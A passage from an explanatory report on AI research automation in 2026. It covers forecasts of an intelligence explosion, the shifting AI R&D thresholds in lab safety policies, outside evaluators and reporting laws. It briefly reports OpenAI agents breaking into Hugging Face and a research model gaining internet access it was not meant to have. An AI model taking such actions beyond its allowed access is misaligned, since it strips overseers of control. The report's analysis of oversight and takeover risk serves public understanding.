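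Mowshowitz, by contrast, was not surprised by the assessment, and notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. But a claim made afterwards to have expected a result is weaker evidence than a numerical forecast recorded beforehand, even a wrong one like Greenblatt's.

The assessment also led to predictions that nobody can check yet. Cotra noted that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Christiano argued in 2018 that weaker AI systems would warn people about stronger ones. He now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this view in *Quickly, There's No Time* but worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised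 but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, he and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what those scores show. Accurate forecasts of the scores can't settle what they show. In the AI Digest group, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected them sooner. METR's assessment is better evidence against Erdil because it concerns research itself, but METR's public case for it still rests largely on an index of benchmarks.

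AI researcher François Chollet has argued that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns will prevent an intelligence explosion. A doubling of the pace doesn't refute his argument, since returns could diminish later. Gary Marcus, another critic, made a more testable claim. Todd recalls that in July 2025, when former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

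### What researchers and the public expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, most of them from leading labs and universities, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then works more independently and finally does research. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

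The path they described has been right so far, but their predictions about secrecy have had more mixed results. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves and a fifth expected public release. Labs have used new models internally first and then released many of them, some only to vetted users.

Researchers at the labs took the idea of explosive growth more seriously than academics did. They had probably seen better models, but they also had more reason to believe in their employers' plans. Only 25 of the 182 invited researchers accepted, so the sample may also lean towards people who find the subject important.

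The Forecasting Research Institute also found a gap between experts and the public. In spring 2026, the median member of the public expected AI to first complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time in 2037, while the median expert expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. At the pace METR reported in November, AI would reach this level earlier than all three forecasts.

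### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI is a much broader milestone than the one in the AI Futures forecasts of 2027, so these later dates don't necessarily contradict those forecasts.

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Median forecasts |
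|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a lab's software engineers | November 2027 to January 2030 (AI Futures authors, August 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace a lab's researchers | May to November 2027 (AI Futures authors, November 2026) |
| AGI, as the panel defines it | Outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

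The panel counts an AI as AGI only if it can do this on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be commercially available, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists. AI could write all of a lab's software for years before it met these conditions in law, teaching and management. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely.

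The wording of a question can greatly change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the technology, was 2116. Even for a single definition, rephrasing the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

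But some disagreement remains even when forecasters use the same milestone. In August 2026 the three AI Futures authors used the same definition of an Automated Coder and the same model, but each entered their own estimates. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They disagreed more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance that it would arrive by April 2030, whereas Lifland gave the same chance for October 2070.

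For METR's small study *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (August 2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would run three times as fast for two years before 2029. The medians were 20 percent for the experts and 8 percent for the superforecasters. When they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent, so evidence of that kind might resolve much of the disagreement. Good results on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would have changed their estimates little, because many already expected such results by 2027.

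The two groups still disagreed widely about the effects of a threefold acceleration. They estimated the probability of extreme outcomes, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or global energy use doubling or halving within a year. Before assuming any acceleration, the experts' median estimate was above 18 percent for every outcome and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. A wide gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. A successful month-long project might therefore persuade both groups that AI research could speed up dramatically, but leave them divided over whether governments need to prepare for a catastrophe.

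## What labs promised to do when a warning came, and what they did

Experts may never agree on what a warning means, but a lab can decide beforehand how it will respond to one. The lab names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and promises to strengthen its safeguards before going further with any model that has it. Anthropic (2026) calls this an "if-then" commitment. The company based its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, on this approach. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

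The approach has worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, including filters on what users ask and what the models answer. Anthropic wasn't certain its models had reached the threshold, but it acted anyway, at a cost it considered reasonable. Safeguards for AI R&D would cost far more, and the lab has strong commercial reasons to want models that can do that work.

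### How Anthropic's threshold changed

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's update page (Anthropic, 2026) record how the AI R&D threshold developed.

| Date | Version | Main change for AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | No AI R&D threshold; the nearest equivalent is a model's ability to replicate and adapt by itself |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Adds a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
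| March 2025 | 2.1 | Splits it into automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarifies that "doubling" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Excludes cases where AI helps a great deal but overall progress is steady or slowing |

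Version 2.0 also removed the original policy's sixfold safety buffer between the models Anthropic had tested and the threshold. The buffer was measured in effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer gives about ten months of lead time, or about five if progress is twice as fast. Anthropic dropped it because nobody could predict with confidence how large it needed to be.

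In its place, Anthropic had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the threshold. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate entry-level research, but warned that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment in earlier versions not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other labs did. Anthropic still publishes the safeguards it thinks every lab should have, but it no longer commits to putting them in place if other labs don't.

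Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other labs or governments to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. And one company might not be able to achieve some of the stronger safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

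Anthropic also argued that if careful labs paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument. Anthropic also could have kept its promise on paper by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. But it admitted that the situation it described had not yet arisen. A commitment gives the public much less protection than it seemed to if the lab withdraws it as AI systems get close to the relevant ability.

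The burden of proof also changed. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so uncertainty counted against the company. Under the current policy, a model meets the threshold only if Anthropic determines that it does. Anthropic can still choose to be cautious when it is uncertain, but uncertainty no longer counts against it automatically.

### The two current tests

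The threshold now has two tests, and passing either one is enough.

One test is whether Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, AI would meet this test once it could do all their work for $5 billion or less. This is close to unaided software development but more demanding, because researchers also choose which questions to pursue.

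The other test requires that AI capabilities are already advancing at twice the earlier rate, or that Anthropic expects them to. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a lab uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient:

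3 × 3 = 9

Effective computing power then grows ninefold. At double the rate, the lab makes two years of progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81

Each year's improvement multiplies the last, so the result is 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity usually wouldn't be enough to achieve this, which is why Anthropic clarified the wording in April.

The baseline is also strict. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

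The July revision also excluded speedups that only offset a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI brings it back to the old pace, the threshold isn't met, even though AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Anthropic reasoned that progress in that case might continue at the same pace rather than accelerate.

That makes sense for a test meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it could miss an important warning sign. If a shortage of chips were hiding AI's contribution, for example, progress could speed up sharply when the chips arrived. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be worth adding. The 2025 version had an earlier threshold, for entry-level research.

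### What happens if the threshold is met

Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behavior, and regular risk reports with outside review. It had launched the security research projects by April 2026.

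Its recommendations for the industry go further. Under them, labs should be able to make a strong argument that even groups backed by leading states could not steal or misuse their models to cause a catastrophe. Controls should also cover a lab's own staff, including its chief executive. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard by itself.

The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that meets the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second case, Anthropic must match their safeguards before continuing.

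Neither situation seems likely at present. Models from OpenAI and Google score close to Anthropic's on several coding benchmarks, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic has a clear lead. The commitment is therefore weakest in the situation many people worry about most, where several labs approach the threshold together and none has adequate safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the choice to the company.

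### From "not yet" to "imminently"

The verdicts on Anthropic's models changed quickly during 2026.

| Date | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | METR | Mythos 5 probably can't fully and reliably automate projects that last several weeks |
| August | Anthropic | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 is well below human researchers, and its effect on the pace of research is in line with the trend |
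| September 23 | METR | Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D |
| By November 2 | Anthropic | Current models haven't crossed the threshold, but future ones may do so soon |
| November 5 | METR | Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before |
| November 6 | Cotra | The threshold appears to have been crossed already |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 does not trigger the threshold |

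These statements conflict less than they seem to, because METR's June and September findings were mainly about whether AI could replace researchers, while the November dispute is about the pace of progress.

The September verdict also shows how a comparison with the trend can mislead. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1's effect on its research was in line with current trends, but one can infer little from this about how steep those trends had become. If the pace of progress has already doubled, a model that only sustains the faster pace would still be in line with the trend.

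Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among the policy changes since the previous report. The revision took effect on July 8, one week before the date of the models METR reviewed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Crossing a threshold is meant to start preparations, so it doesn't mean that a disaster is close.

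The next statement came in an S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports the company's explanation that this referred to future models. Three days later METR published its estimate, and Cotra concluded from it that the threshold had already been met.

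Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's report. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model's strengths in coding and science. The Mythos 5.2 system card did not treat the model as crossing the AI R&D threshold. Mowshowitz objected strongly because METR had just published its estimate.

Yet Anthropic also declared, as Zinner reported, that it had met one of its capability thresholds. The verdict on Mythos 5.2 and this declaration can both be true if the verdict concerns one model and the declaration concerns the company's pace. The test does count progress that Anthropic only expects. The distinction affects, for example, Anthropic's duty to get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, which applies when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If only the company's pace has crossed it, it is less clear which model would trigger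 the duty.

### The case that the threshold was already crossed

Cotra's argument follows the wording of the policy, which requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's guess of 80 percent easily meets that condition.

METR's figure of 1.9 times the normal rate is just below the policy's threshold of two. In the policy's example, it would mean about a 65-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. The interval around METR's figure suggests the true figure is about as likely to be above two as below it, ignoring the other uncertainties in the index.

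Anthropic can also count the progress it expects. METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead, and if Anthropic agrees and believes the current figure is 1.9, it should probably expect that figure to pass 2 soon. The filing's phrase "may imminently meet" implies nearly as much.

A warning threshold should also allow for error. A lab that waits until it is sure progress has doubled will usually have passed the threshold already. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons while it was still unsure whether it had passed the relevant threshold, and the same reasoning would support treating a measured 1.9-fold increase as a doubling.

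### The case that it was not

The best objection concerns the cause of the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 and still updated, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's report by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. The speed-up that came with reasoning models in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

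Each lab had therefore sped up once, by about the same amount. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough to cause it. nostalgebraist questions why Anthropic's acceleration would have a different cause, since large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may just have begun producing gains later there.

The policy requires Anthropic to compare its pace with the fastest extended progress it has observed without significant help from AI. The wording doesn't make clear whether progress at other labs counts. If OpenAI's progress after 2024 counts, Anthropic's current pace is only somewhat faster than the baseline, far short of double.

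There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the acceleration METR measured, though Anthropic may have used much less reinforcement learning at first. METR, which saw internal data, also thought AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine the redacted evidence.

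On balance, Cotra's reading fits the test's wording better, because the test requires only plausible attribution and includes expected progress. But the public evidence can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. If that explanation is right, Anthropic's progress should settle at the new pace, as OpenAI's did. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. Another year of results from unreleased models would help a lot to show which is right, but some forecasters expect less than a year of lead time.

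Anthropic also has a business interest in the threshold it is judging. It told investors that "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, was central to its plans and that it would lose to its rivals without it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic therefore wants to reach the ability that its safety policy treats as a danger. This is a good reason to have someone else make the decision, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 was wrong. Another reason is that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one when it summarised its staff survey on Opus 4.6, as METR found in its May review.

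### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds for the same ability. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Lab | Test for full automation | Test for faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI |
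| OpenAI | An agent is better than human research scientists | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

If AI doubled the pace of progress at all three labs, Anthropic would meet its threshold and Google DeepMind probably would too. OpenAI would still be well short of its highest level, which requires a fivefold speedup. But OpenAI's response at that level would be stricter, because its framework calls for halting further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. A late threshold with a strict response may protect people less than an early one with a moderate response, because much of the lead time is gone before the lab has to act.

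OpenAI also has a lower level, reached when AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. The "research intern" it announced in September sounds close to that level. Google DeepMind's wording gives no number, which leaves the lab more room for judgment. In October it reported no significant speed-up from AI, so on that evidence it had not reached its level for faster progress.

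OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made its strongest promises depend partly on what competitors do. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

### Pauses and proposed limits

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice, though neither pause followed a finding that AI could automate research. It announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning on August 18, 2026, four weeks after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

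In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI described the changes it had made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI must also review a model before staff can use it and again before the public can.

The pauses show that a leading lab can stop work on its best models and resume within weeks. They also show that a visible incident can prompt action faster than a measurement. Nobody has to argue about whether a model reached the internet, but whether an index comes out at 1.9 or 2 depends on how one builds it. However, a gradual increase in research automation may never produce such an incident.

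Labs have been more willing to discuss industry-wide limits than to accept limits alone. Brinsa recounts that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, warning that AI was increasingly building its own successors. But as Mowshowitz reads the October filing, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if its rivals did too.

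On November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only when they can show that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that their suggested measure was perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

Here loss is the average prediction error that researchers use in scaling laws, and e is about 2.718. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on ability would be a perplexity that labs agree not to go below.

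Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He added that a limit on it would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's objection is especially important for software development, because reinforcement learning can make coding agents better at finishing projects without making them better at predicting text. A lab could therefore stay within the agreed limit while its agents learned to work unaided. An agreement that also limited research automation would address this more directly, but the labs would first have to agree on how to measure that automation. Still, within five days two rivals had discussed a common limit in public and one had published its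 figures. Neither has yet given anything up, but this is more cooperation than one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms.

### Outside assessors inside the labs

Both companies have also given outsiders access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

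This is a considerable improvement on earlier terms. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report when it wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and Anthropic had the right to stop publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But because Anthropic could have kept the whole review secret, readers have to trust that METR would have told the public about a less favorable result.

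In mid-November OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed subject to examine and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors who work inside a lab can see unreleased models' results and changes in how staff work, so they might notice an acceleration months before the public could. But they can't order the lab to stop, and they could be reluctant to criticise it because they depend on it for access. For their early notice to be useful, they need a way to warn governments quickly, without waiting for the lab to approve the wording of a public report.

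### What labs have to report about internal use

Much of the evidence about research automation comes from models that labs use internally, where the law gives outsiders only a limited view.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering the subject. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from their own internal use of models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public doesn't normally see the summaries. The law's definition of catastrophic risk centres on mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident, so a lab could double its pace of research without any event that meets it.

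New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will similarly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The reporting rule would have suited the Hugging Face break-in better than a gradual rise in the share of research done by AI.

In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time it goes on the European market. The code lists automated AI research among the abilities to consider, and asks companies to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk. This comes unusually close to requiring advance warning. But a lab may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it, so the report could arrive after the model has sped up research.

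The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could require auditors to check how much of the research is done by AI, but whether they will isn't clear from the published deadlines.

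Anthropic's policy is more specific than these rules in one respect. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. Its regular risk reports must also include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But Anthropic decides when a model meets these conditions, and it can rewrite the policy.

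None of these laws clearly requires labs to report the spending figures that Chan and colleagues want, so the hidden automation they warn about remains possible. AI's share of Anthropic's research rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, and the public knows this because Anthropic chose to publish the figure. A regulator could receive every safety framework and incident report on time and still not learn of such a rise.
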